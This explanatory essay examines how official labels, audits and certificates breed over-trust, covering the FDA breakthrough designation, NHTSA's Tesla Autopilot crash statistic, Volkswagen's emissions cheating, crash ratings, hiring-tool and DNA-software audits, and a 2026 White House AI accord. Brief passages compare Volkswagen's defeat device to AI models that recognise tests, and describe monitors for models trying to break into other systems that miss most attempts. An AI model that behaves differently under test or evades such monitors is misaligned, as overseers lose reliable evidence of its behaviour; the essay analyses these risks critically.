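An official term can mislead even when the agency defines it precisely and nobody lies. Since 2012 the FDA has been able to designate a drug a "breakthrough therapy" if preliminary evidence suggests a substantial improvement over existing treatments for a serious condition. The designation speeds up the drug's development and review, but it does not mean the drug has proved to be better.

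In a randomised experiment published in 2015, Tamar Krishnamurti and colleagues gave 597 people a short description of a newly approved cancer drug. About one in ten of those given only the facts thought the drug was very or completely effective, compared with about one in four of those whose description also called it a "breakthrough" or "promising". The facts were the same, so the evidence did not justify the increase. This shows excess trust more clearly than most of the experiments with AI labels, in which the label might have told people something new.

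Doctors also misread the term "breakthrough". In a 2016 survey by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, about half of 692 physicians wrongly believed that a drug needs strong evidence to earn the designation. Given two otherwise similar drugs, 94% preferred the one with the breakthrough label. That preference may be reasonable, since even a weak sign of quality can break a tie. The mistaken belief about the evidence is more troubling, because it could lead a doctor to choose a new drug over an older one with a better record.

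The FDA now also has a breakthrough programme for devices, so an AI product can be called a "breakthrough" before anyone has strong evidence that it works. A plainer name, such as "priority review", would describe what the agency is doing without suggesting that it has already judged the product.

### Slow devices and fast software

Medical devices are in some ways a best case for early assurance, because most change slowly and doctors record many of the harms. An implant stays the same for years after surgery. If an implant model ruptures too often, surgeons see the ruptures and can report them. Such reports helped bring inspectors to PIP.

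AI devices already fit this description less well. The Swedish trial tested version 1.7 of Transpara on women screened in 2021 and 2022, and its full results appeared in January 2026. That same month, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared this version with version 2.1 on mammograms from women whose later diagnoses were known. Version 2.1 gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers detected by screening, while version 1.7 did so for 87.1%. The two versions were almost equal for interval cancers, at 44.5% and 45.0%.

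This looks like an improvement, since in the Swedish procedure a mammogram with the highest score gets a second reader. But nobody has tested the new version in a randomised trial, and a new trial of each version would always finish too late. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run later versions on them and compare the scores with what happened to the women, but this cannot show how radiologists will react to the new scores. Lång and colleagues also warn that good trial results could lead radiologists to rely too much on the AI over time. The radiologists in the trial were mostly experienced and knew which mammograms the AI had scored, so they may have been more careful than their successors will be.

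Most AI products also lack anything like a cancer registry, so the errors that doctors overlook in AI-drafted notes may never be discovered. The note-taking tool's vendor could copy part of the Swedish method by keeping a few thousand recorded consultations with carefully checked notes and testing every new version on them. To learn whether doctors still catch the remaining errors, the hospital would have to keep checking a sample of signed notes against the recordings.

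## Cars: driver-assistance claims, ratings and approvals

Carmakers in the US certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates afterwards if something seems wrong. American buyers therefore have no official certificate for a driver-assistance system, and they may treat the outcome of an investigation as one. In January 2017 NHTSA closed an inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot, which steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. The agency reported that Teslas had crashed almost 40% less often after Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was installed. Outsiders later saw the data and found that it did not support the figure.

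### How NHTSA arrived at 40%

NHTSA's inquiry followed a death in Florida in May 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot hit the side of a lorry crossing the highway. Neither the driver nor the automatic brakes reacted, although the lorry should have been visible for at least seven seconds. In *ODI Resume* (2017), which closed the inquiry, NHTSA reported no defects and no incidents in which the systems had not performed as designed. But Tesla had not designed the brakes to respond to crossing traffic, so the car met its specification even though it did not brake for the lorry. NHTSA also accepted that Tesla's warnings dealt with the separate risk that real drivers would not supervise the car closely enough.

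The agency calculated crash rates by dividing the number of crashes that set off an airbag by the miles driven. It counted 86 such crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer, or 1.33 per million, and 192 in 235.9 million miles afterwards, or 0.81 per million. The report gave the rates but not these counts. The agency disclosed in a footnote that the later rate covered all miles in cars that had Autosteer, whether or not the driver was using it.

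Quality Control Systems Corp., a Maryland statistics firm, sued for the data and received them in November 2018. Its paper *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) shows that the mileage at installation was known for only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars. For the rest, Tesla had supplied the last reading before installation, the first reading after it, both or neither. NHTSA counted missing miles as zero. For example, if a car crashed at 4,000 miles, received Autosteer at 8,000 and had its first recorded reading at 10,000, NHTSA would have counted one crash and no miles before Autosteer.

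Eighteen of the 86 earlier crashes involved cars with no earlier miles on record. Another 8,881 cars had gaps between their two mileage readings, and NHTSA assigned these roughly 59 million miles to neither period. The table shows the firm's totals recalculated under different assumptions about these miles.

| Treatment of the missing mileage | Crashes per million miles before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
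| NHTSA's method | 1.33 | 0.81 | −39% |
| Leave out the 18 crashes with no matching miles | 1.05 | 0.81 | −22% |
| Also assign all of the gap to the period after Autosteer | 1.05 | 0.65 | −38% |
| Or split the gap equally | 0.72 | 0.72 | None |
| Or assign all of the gap to the period before Autosteer | 0.55 | 0.81 | +48% |
| Use only the 5,714 cars with complete records | 0.76 | 1.21 | +59% |

The data are therefore compatible with a large benefit, a large harm or no effect. The last row looks the most trustworthy because it needs no guesses. *NHTSA claim concerning safety correlation of Tesla SW* (Bishop, 2019) gives error margins of 0.13 and 0.15 for the row's two rates, so the increase is unlikely to be chance alone. But the cars in this row are only 13% of the total and may not be typical. Quality Control Systems Corp. also found that, among these cars, those with more miles were less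 likely to have crashed, which made the firm doubt even this part of the data.

A better comparison would have included Teslas of the same age that never received Autopilot, but NHTSA did not ask for data on them. In 2018 the Highway Loss Data Institute, which analyses insurance claims, found 13% fewer collision claims for cars with Autopilot enabled and no significant change in injury claims. Autopilot may well have prevented some minor crashes, but a 13% reduction is much smaller than 40%.

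### A rough check becomes an endorsement

NHTSA stated in its closing report that ending the inquiry was not a finding that no defect existed. But an article in Claims Journal (2017) opened by saying that Tesla's driver-assistance features "have been vindicated", and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted the 40% figure the same day.

Tesla was still using the figure more than a year later. After a driver died in a Model X on Autopilot in March 2018, the company said in a statement that the US government had found that Autopilot reduced crash rates by as much as 40% (reproduced in CleanTechnica's *Autopilot Engaged Prior To Tesla Model X Crash*, 2018). Tesla was citing a government agency as the authority for a figure based on Tesla's own mileage and airbag data, which, as Stanford CIS (2018) pointed out, neither Tesla nor NHTSA would let anyone see.

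In May 2018 NHTSA contradicted Tesla. According to Insurance Journal (2018), the agency called its analysis a "cursory comparison" that "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology". It had wanted to know whether cars with Autosteer crashed more often, in which case it might have investigated further. A crude calculation can be good enough for that purpose, since errors in the mileage would hardly have mattered if the crash rate had tripled, but it can't support a claim that a product prevents 40% of crashes.

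Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, told Claims Journal (2019) that NHTSA was overworked and had done a rough calculation that people then took too seriously. This, rather than deception, is probably the right explanation. But NHTSA published the number in an official report without the counts it was based on, resisted releasing the data, and took more than fifteen months to explain publicly what the number was for.

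### The gap between drivers' expectations and the system

NHTSA opened another defect inquiry into Autopilot in 2021 and came to a very different conclusion. Its *ODI Resume* (2024) describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489, for reasons such as another driver being at fault or insufficient data. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard. Misuse apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes.

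NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes for which investigators could measure this. In 82% of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Yet these drivers had satisfied the car's checks on their attention. In July 2023 a Tesla travelling at highway speed in Virginia struck a lorry turning across its path, much as in Florida seven years earlier.

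The agency also criticised the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver is not in control. Other carmakers generally use words like "assist". In 2017 NHTSA had treated the name as outside the scope of its inquiry.

This evidence does not show whether Autopilot raised or lowered the total number of crashes. Tesla learns mainly of crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. The agency instead examined how the crashes happened. It found strong evidence that some drivers trusted the system too much, but that evidence does not show that the 40% claim was the reason. The name Autopilot may have misled them, or they may have grown used to a system that usually worked, as people do in vigilance experiments.

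The 2017 report may have affected the regulator more than drivers. Quality Control Systems Corp. complained in 2019 that NHTSA had shown no interest in reopening its inquiry despite further serious crashes. The agency was also short of staff, so it is impossible to know whether it would have acted sooner without the report's favourable statistic.

Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023 and changed the warnings through a software update. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of them, almost 99%, as remedied. That figure counts cars that received the update and doesn't measure whether their drivers now pay attention. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that updated cars had already been involved in at least 20 crashes when NHTSA began to examine whether the remedy was adequate. With the cabin camera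 covered, the agency's testers could find no difference in when the warnings began.

### The Benavides verdict and the California ruling

In April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in his Tesla in Florida when he reached down for his phone. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend. Tesla argued in *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2023) that McGee was pressing the accelerator, that the car had warned him it would not brake, and that he knew the car was his responsibility. All of this could be true of a driver with false confidence in the car, since a driver can accept legal responsibility for a car and still expect it to stop.

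In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Model S crash and awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company. The case is now on appeal. 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking the court to overturn the award or limit the punitive part to three times the compensation, about $129 million. If a favourable finding like NHTSA's had brought immunity from lawsuits, as some proposals for AI certification would, no jury would have heard the case.

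California regulators accused Tesla of falsely advertising Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Tesla replied that the state had implicitly approved the branding by not objecting for years, according to Storyfa's *Tesla Autopilot Was Uniquely Risky—and May Still Be*. Tesla was in effect treating the regulators' silence as assurance. The argument failed, and in December 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted an administrative judge's decision that the marketing was deceptive. The department threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars for 30 days, but dropped the threat in February 2026 after the company stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing.

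### How many miles it takes

Even complete mileage records may be too short to support a claim about deaths, because fatal crashes are so rare. The rule of thumb from Utah's AI prescriptions applies here too: *n* clean miles rule out rates above about 3/*n*. It comes from setting (1 − *q*)ⁿ, the chance of *n* clean miles at a rate of *q* per mile, equal to 5% and taking logarithms:

*n* × ln(1 − *q*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

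For very small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is almost exactly −*q*, so *q* ≈ 3/*n*.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND used this reasoning for self-driving cars. Americans then suffered about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that a car is at least no worse than that, its maker needs

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take some 8.8 billion miles, because one would have to observe about 96 deaths.

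Tesla made a premature claim about Autopilot's safety after the fatal 2016 crash in Florida. The company wrote that this was the first known death in just over 130 million miles on Autopilot, compared with one every 94 million miles for all US vehicles. But one death in 130 million miles is compatible with a true rate far below the national average or as high as 3.6 per 100 million miles, more than three times that average. The national figure also includes motorcycles, old cars and dangerous country roads, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

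Developers can get useful results sooner by counting events more common than fatal crashes. If airbag crashes happen roughly once per million miles, about 3 million miles without one would show that a car crashes no more often than that. This method assumes that whatever prevents ordinary crashes also prevents fatal ones. The assumption would be wrong for a system that brakes well in traffic jams but does not detect crossing lorries.

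### The Dutch approval of Full Self-Driving

European authorities must approve a car before it goes on sale. On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that also handles city streets. Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands* (2026) reports that this was the first such approval in Europe and followed more than 18 months of testing. Despite the product's name, the driver remains responsible and must be ready to take over.

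RDW initially announced that strict driver monitoring made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". In June Reuters reported on figures that Tesla had shown to Dutch and Swedish officials. On one slide, Tesla claimed that cars using the system travel more than seven times farther between crashes than the average US driver (Stan, 2026, *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*). Independent researchers called such comparisons invalid.

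If a comparison counts only airbag crashes for cars using a driver-assistance system but every police-reported crash for the baseline, a system that changes nothing will look more than five times safer, because airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. Tesla says it draws its US baseline from several government databases, including one limited to crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. That would reduce the mismatch, but it would not correct for differences in the cars' ages or where people drive them.

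The Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval, as Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*. The regulator, RDW, denied that Tesla had misled it and published *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. RDW had compared cars using the system in Europe with recent European Teslas without it, which is a much fairer comparison than one with the average American driver. It had also had its own experts review Tesla's statistics and had carried out more than 1,000 test runs. RDW now claimed only that the system was "at least as safe as" others, which is easier to defend.

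Outsiders cannot check the comparison because Tesla asked for the file to remain sealed, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026). Nobody could have found NHTSA's 2017 error without the underlying records. RDW may have made no such error, but the public cannot verify that without the file.

RDW adds that nearly 40,000 cars with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres (roughly 15 million miles) in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". At the US death rate, ordinary cars would average 0.16 deaths over that distance and have about an 85% chance of none, so the absence of deaths is almost no evidence of safety. An absence of airbag crashes would be much stronger evidence, since the early Teslas would have had about 12 at their lower rate. But RDW does not define "relevant" or say how many of those kilometres were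 driven with the system switched on. As in Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals, the record also reflects the combined performance of the system and the people supervising it.

RDW has kept some control over the product since approving it. It requires safety reports every month instead of every year. In November it approved changes that Tesla had requested, including a lower limit on how far the software may exceed the speed limit. On a street with a limit of 50 kilometres per hour, the maximum falls from 75 to 55 (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Few people who heard that the system was officially approved would have guessed that it could drive at 75 there. The change is an improvement, but it also means that the record from June was for a product with different settings.

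The product's European name is now "Tesla Assisted Driving", which describes it more accurately. EU governments may vote on 15 December on extending the approval to all member states, according to a *Q&A* (2026) from ETSC, a road safety group in Brussels. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), ETSC objected that a single national decision could open cities across Europe to hands-off driving. Other governments can examine the evidence before they vote, but a busy ministry may assume that the Dutch have already checked it.

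*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two recent fatal crashes in America involving Teslas that had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. The crashes are hard to interpret because Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports. RDW also stresses that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable. If so, American crashes and Tesla's American mileage are both weak evidence about the safety of the European version.

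### Volkswagen's test-recognising software

RDW ran some of its tests on public roads, whereas emissions regulators long relied on laboratory tests, in which a car stands on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised this test from signs such as speed, air pressure, how long the engine had been running and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. The software ran the car's pollution controls fully when these signs matched the test and turned them down on the road.

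In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a recall that did not fix the excess emissions. In September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its new models, it admitted using software to cheat emissions tests. The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

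More tests of the same kind would only have made regulators more confident in a wrong answer, as with AI models that recognise tests. Testers whom the company had not hired exposed the software by changing the test conditions.

The fraud also drew attention to a weakness in the laboratory test that did not depend on cheating. Another study from 2014 found that modern European diesels on the road emitted on average about seven times the European limit, and regulators never showed that most of their makers had cheated. A car tuned to do well at gentle laboratory speeds can pollute heavily on a steep hill without any software that detects tests. In 2017 the EU therefore added a road test, initially with a limit 2.1 times as high as in the laboratory. The higher limit was partly a concession to carmakers, but it applied to conditions much closer to normal driving.

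### Crash ratings that became harder to earn

Of the examples from the car industry, crash ratings best support starting assurance early. Euro NCAP, a European safety body, published its first results in 1997. Carmakers protested that the criteria were too severe for any car to earn four stars for occupant protection. A Volvo earned four within months, and in 2001 a Renault became the first car to earn five.

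Euro NCAP has raised its requirements repeatedly since then. The Fiat Punto earned five stars in 2005 and none in 2017, although it was still largely the same car. A five-star rating therefore applies only to a particular year's test, and someone who buys an old car because of its stars may overestimate its safety. But without the rising thresholds, almost every new car would eventually have earned five stars, and buyers could not have used the rating to choose between them.

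Researchers have also checked the star ratings against real injuries, which few AI assessors can do yet. In 2010 Anders Kullgren and colleagues used Swedish records of two-car collisions to compare how the occupants of each car had fared. The risk of serious or fatal injury was 23% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars. The risk of death alone was 68% lower, with a margin of error of 32 points either way. The ratings did identify safer cars, but they were not the only reason those cars were safer, because five-star cars were generally newer and new laws also required better protection.

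Carmakers also improved what the testers measured and sometimes little else. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, began a test in which the driver's front corner of the car hits a barrier. Manufacturers strengthened that corner. In 2016 IIHS tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned the top grade on the driver's side, and only one would have earned that grade on the passenger's side. IIHS then began to rate the passenger's side, and manufacturers strengthened that too. The original test had made drivers safer, but front passengers had less protection than the grade suggested.

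These ratings changed cars, and drivers had little need to change their behavior, because a stronger frame protects even someone who has never heard of it. The Swedish comparison measured injuries in crashes, not how often crashes happened, so it cannot rule out that people in safer cars drove less carefully.

Driver assistance is different because its safety depends on the driver's attention. Euro NCAP began grading such systems in 2020. It scored cars separately on how much they helped the driver and how well they kept the driver engaged, and counted only the lower score towards the total, so that strong assistance could not make up for failing to keep the driver engaged. Tesla's Model 3 had some of the best technology in the test and scored 87 for assistance, but only its 36 for engagement counted, and its overall grade was "moderate".

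In March 2024, a month before NHTSA announced the critical safety gap, IIHS graded 14 systems on how well they monitor drivers and prevent misuse. It rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, including both of Tesla's. The Tesla grades were for pre-recall software that most owners no longer had. Later that year IIHS reported little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

It is too early to say whether these grades make drivers more attentive. Carmakers can respond to the grades by adding cameras and more frequent warnings, but drivers can answer warnings without watching the road. In a small IIHS study, people using Autopilot learned within weeks to answer the warnings before they escalated. To find out whether a good grade means safer driving, researchers would have to compare crash rates in well-graded and poorly graded cars, counting only miles driven with the system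 on.

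## What regulators and buyers infer from audits and compliance certificates

The main readers of audits and compliance certificates are officials, judges and purchasing departments. They may use an audit to decide whether to investigate a company, admit evidence in court or sign a contract. They know more than most consumers, but when one of them reads too much into an audit, the mistake can affect thousands of people.

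### New York City's hiring-tool audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates in advance that it uses the tool. Auditors need no licence, but the law disqualifies anyone who helped build or sell the tool or has a financial stake in the company.

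The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, of each racial or ethnic group, and of each combination of the two. The main result is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 28% of women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.70. US federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign of discrimination, but New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, although it could still face a lawsuit under other laws. Because the law sets no passing score, an employer that advertises having "passed" its bias audit has only published its results.

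The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good employees. A tool that chose applicants at random would, on average, have a perfect ratio of 1. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability either.

Even for race and sex, the posted figure may describe other employers. The city lets a vendor pool data from several customers, and an employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own data. In this invented example, one employer's results differ sharply from those of nine others.

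| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| One employer | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Nine other employers | 360 of 900 | 360 of 900 | 1.00 |
| Pooled audit | 400 of 1,000 | 380 of 1,000 | 0.95 |

The first employer could post a ratio of 0.95 while its own was 0.50. A woman who read the summary before applying there would be badly misinformed, although the auditor had made no mistake.

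Few job applicants have had an audit summary to read. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 required notices to candidates.

The employers that posted no audit were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that their tools were exempt. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives an AI score and an interview equal weight can decide that it needs no audit, and outsiders cannot check that decision. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance", because a missing report is evidence of neither compliance nor a violation. Employers with embarrassing ratios have the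 most to gain from deciding that they are exempt, so the posted audits may make the tools in use look better than they are.

New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received two complaints in about two years, and three-quarters of the reviewers' test calls to the city's helpline about these tools did not reach the department. Department staff had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. If all 17 were real, the department's detection rate was about 6%.

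The evidence suggests that few employers visibly complied with the law and that the city hardly enforced it. It doesn't show that officials relaxed because they trusted the audits. The department relied on complaints from the start, and people who don't know that software rejected them are unlikely to complain. The department's own check may have given it false confidence that employers were obeying the law, but that is different from false confidence in the hiring tools.

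### DNA-matching software in court

American courts provide better evidence of officials relying on audits. Forensic laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to interpret complex DNA samples, such as a swab that contains DNA from several people. The software reports a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed / probability of the data if an unknown person contributed instead

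A ratio of 1,000 means that the data are 1,000 times as probable if the suspect's DNA is in the sample as if it is not. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading products, say that 91 US laboratories use it and that it has been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

Before a forensic laboratory uses DNA-analysis software such as STRmix on real cases, it tests the software on samples whose contributors are known. Since 2020 a national standard, ASB 018, has set requirements for these tests. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) treat the tests as audits and compare five reports on STRmix, from four laboratories, with the standard. All five complied on the most lenient reading of the standard's wording, although only one claimed compliance and three predated it.

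The standard is mainly meant to make laboratories find out which kinds of sample the software handles reliably and use it only on those. None of the five reports set such a limit. They described false results with phrases such as "not unexpected", or assumed that a trained analyst would notice the problem, without testing this.

Some of the tests left out the analyst, who has to tell the software how many people contributed to a sample. A wrong number can distort the result. In one New York City report, analysts guessed too low for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures. The Maryland and Palm Beach laboratories gave the software the true number in their tests, but nobody knows that number in a real case, so their results may be better than a court should expect.

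In Maryland's tests, the software wrongly linked people to a sample in up to 1.3% of comparisons and missed true contributors in up to 16%. The report concludes that it performed "as expected", but does not state what performance the laboratory would have found unacceptable. At 1.3%, comparing a sample with 1,000 non-contributors would wrongly link about 13 of them to it, which a defence lawyer might consider far too many.

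The standard permits all this because it only requires laboratories to "address" accuracy, "consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors and perform "sufficient" studies. Maryland tested 17 five-person mixtures and New York City tested 40. Even if every test had gone well, the true failure rate for such mixtures could be as high as 16% in Maryland and 7% in New York City, by the same calculation that applies to Utah's AI prescriptions.

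In *United States v. Anderson*, the court found that a product of this type complied with the relevant standards, including ASB 018, and counted this in favour of admitting its results. How much compliance should count depends on a likelihood ratio, which is how often adequate audits comply compared with inadequate ones. Suppose a judge thinks that half of all laboratory audits are adequate, and that adequate ones always comply. If 95% of inadequate audits also comply, learning that an audit complied should raise the judge's confidence that it is adequate only from 50% to 51%. If the standard were strict enough that only 20% of inadequate audits complied, the judge's confidence should rise to 83%.

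The real share is unknown, and Jin and colleagues have only limited evidence. They found five public reports where they would have expected about 100, and an official assessor might read the standard more strictly than they did. Two of the researchers also often testify as experts in cases involving such software. But the three reports written before the standard existed would have satisfied the lenient reading unchanged, which suggests that compliance is easy.

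Other judges have used audits to restrict the evidence. In *United States v. Ortiz* and *United States v. Johnston*, the courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratories had tested. These laboratories, unlike the four in the study, had evidently set limits that a judge could apply. An audit that states such limits can make a court more careful, because a judge cannot tell from a finding of compliance alone whether the tests covered samples like the one in the case.

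### The badges on a vendor's website

A hospital's purchasing department may see several compliance badges on an AI note-taking vendor's website. One may be for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. Another may be for SOC 2, which comes from the American accountants' professional body, the AICPA, and covers controls over areas such as data security. A third may be for AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It comes from AIUC, a start-up that also arranges insurance for these agents.

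| Scheme | What the assessor examines | What a buyer may reasonably conclude | What a buyer may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews | The vendor has a process for dealing with AI risks | The notes are accurate |
| SOC 2 | Controls over security and any other areas the vendor selects, such as privacy | The controls existed or worked as the vendor described | The AI is safe for patients |
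| AIUC-1 | An agent's safeguards and behaviour, including tests for invented answers, data leaks and manipulation | The agent did well in those tests at the time | It will do as well on a noisy ward or after the next update |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can be valuable. If a clinical note-taking tool starts to omit allergies, a vendor with a working management system should have somebody responsible for investigating. But the vendor decides how many omissions are acceptable, and two certified vendors could choose very different limits.

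In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm writes a report with an opinion on the vendor's controls. The report is not a certificate, although vendors often advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified". A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often between three months and a year. The opinion can be favourable even if the report lists individual failures, such as former employees who kept their access for weeks. A buyer who looks only at the badge will not learn about these failures or which type of report the vendor has.

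The report may also leave out important suppliers. If the note-taking tool sends recordings to another company's language model, the vendor can exclude that company's controls from the audit's scope. The report typically lists controls that customers have to operate themselves, such as closing the accounts of doctors who leave. A hospital that sees the badge and assumes security is taken care of may skip these steps, even though the vendor's controls depend on them.

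AIUC-1 comes closest to testing what the buyer cares about. Desai (2026) reports in *Schellman CEO* that the AICPA and AIUC have announced a joint offering that pairs it with a SOC 2 examination. AIUC-1 includes a new round of tests every quarter, which is much better than a single test before launch. Still, a vendor that updated its agent every week would release about 13 versions between rounds. A buyer would also need to know how often a faulty agent passes the tests.

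Buyers read too much into these schemes partly because purchasing forms encourage it. A form that asks "Is the supplier certified?" records a yes or no, but not which product, risks or suppliers the assessor examined. People in the Swiss label survey overgeneralized in a similar way, from data handling to the quality of an AI's decisions.

Checking less because of a report is not always a mistake, since SOC 2 exists partly so that a vendor's customers don't each have to inspect the same controls. The practice can still reduce the total amount of checking. Suppose that an outside audit has a 40% chance of finding a serious fault in a product, and that a customer's own trial has only a 10% chance. If ten customers run independent trials and report what they find, the chance that at least one finds the fault is

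1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

If all ten customers rely on the audit instead of their own trials, the chance of finding the fault falls to 40%. If they use both, it rises to 79%. With only two customers, their own trials would find the fault 19% of the time, so replacing them with the audit would improve the chance of finding it. However, customers would have to tell each other about any fault they found, and hospitals may have no easy way to do so.

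There is little good data on how often buyers drop their own trials after seeing an audit or compliance certificate. These schemes are limited in scope, so buyers could easily trust a product too much, but that doesn't establish how many do.

### The White House accord

The largest AI companies have now promised audits too. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), although Trump called it morally binding.

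Under the accord, each company will monitor its most capable models, during both training and use, for dangerous abilities and attempts to access other systems. An internal team, and then an independent auditor or evaluator, will check that this monitoring works. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The signatories declared that these four layers would give customers and the public confidence that the technology is "operating as intended", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). But the auditors assess whether the controls are operating as intended, which is a narrower question. Suppose a company designs a monitor to catch the most obvious 30% of a model's attempts to break into other systems, and the monitor reliably does so. An auditor could truthfully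 report that the control is operating as intended, even though the monitor misses the other 70% of attempts and the technology is not operating as anyone intended.

The accord set no dates. The White House announced several deadlines on 3 December, after officials met the companies, but none for finishing an audit. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date.

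A company could therefore announce in January that it has an external auditor before that auditor has examined anything. Hiring an auditor is useful, but it is not evidence about a model. The deadlines also allow companies to choose their auditors up to a month before they finish writing the standards that the auditors will presumably check. An early start could help if the auditors point out weaknesses in the drafts, but it could also compromise the auditors, since they would later be judging standards they had helped write.

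Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution objects that the accord lets the companies set the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*). Desai, who heads the audit firm Schellman, similarly complains that it does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep their promise with audits of very different quality, and customers could mistake a narrow finding for a general endorsement. Her firm sells AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter rules about who may perform them, but the accord does leave these points undefined. It also does not specify how much auditors must see, so the lowest of the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose might satisfy it.

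Outside reviewers can find weaknesses in a company's monitoring. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, did so in its October 2026 report *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*.

### Few standards for auditors to follow

The new auditors will find little agreement on how to do their work. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 documents on auditing how an AI system's parts work together and how the system interacts with its users and surroundings. Fewer than 5% of the documents (at most two) referred to an established standard or certification. They contained more than 28 approaches, meant to assess 33 qualities such as fairness and robustness. Fewer than half used the word "auditor", and those that did differed on whether the auditor should come from outside the organisation.

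These figures do not describe all AI audits. About two-thirds of the documents proposed or described an approach rather than applying an existing one. The researchers also searched mainly academic databases in November 2024, so they would have missed much commercial work and everything published since. The review is better evidence of how unsettled the research was than of what auditors do today.

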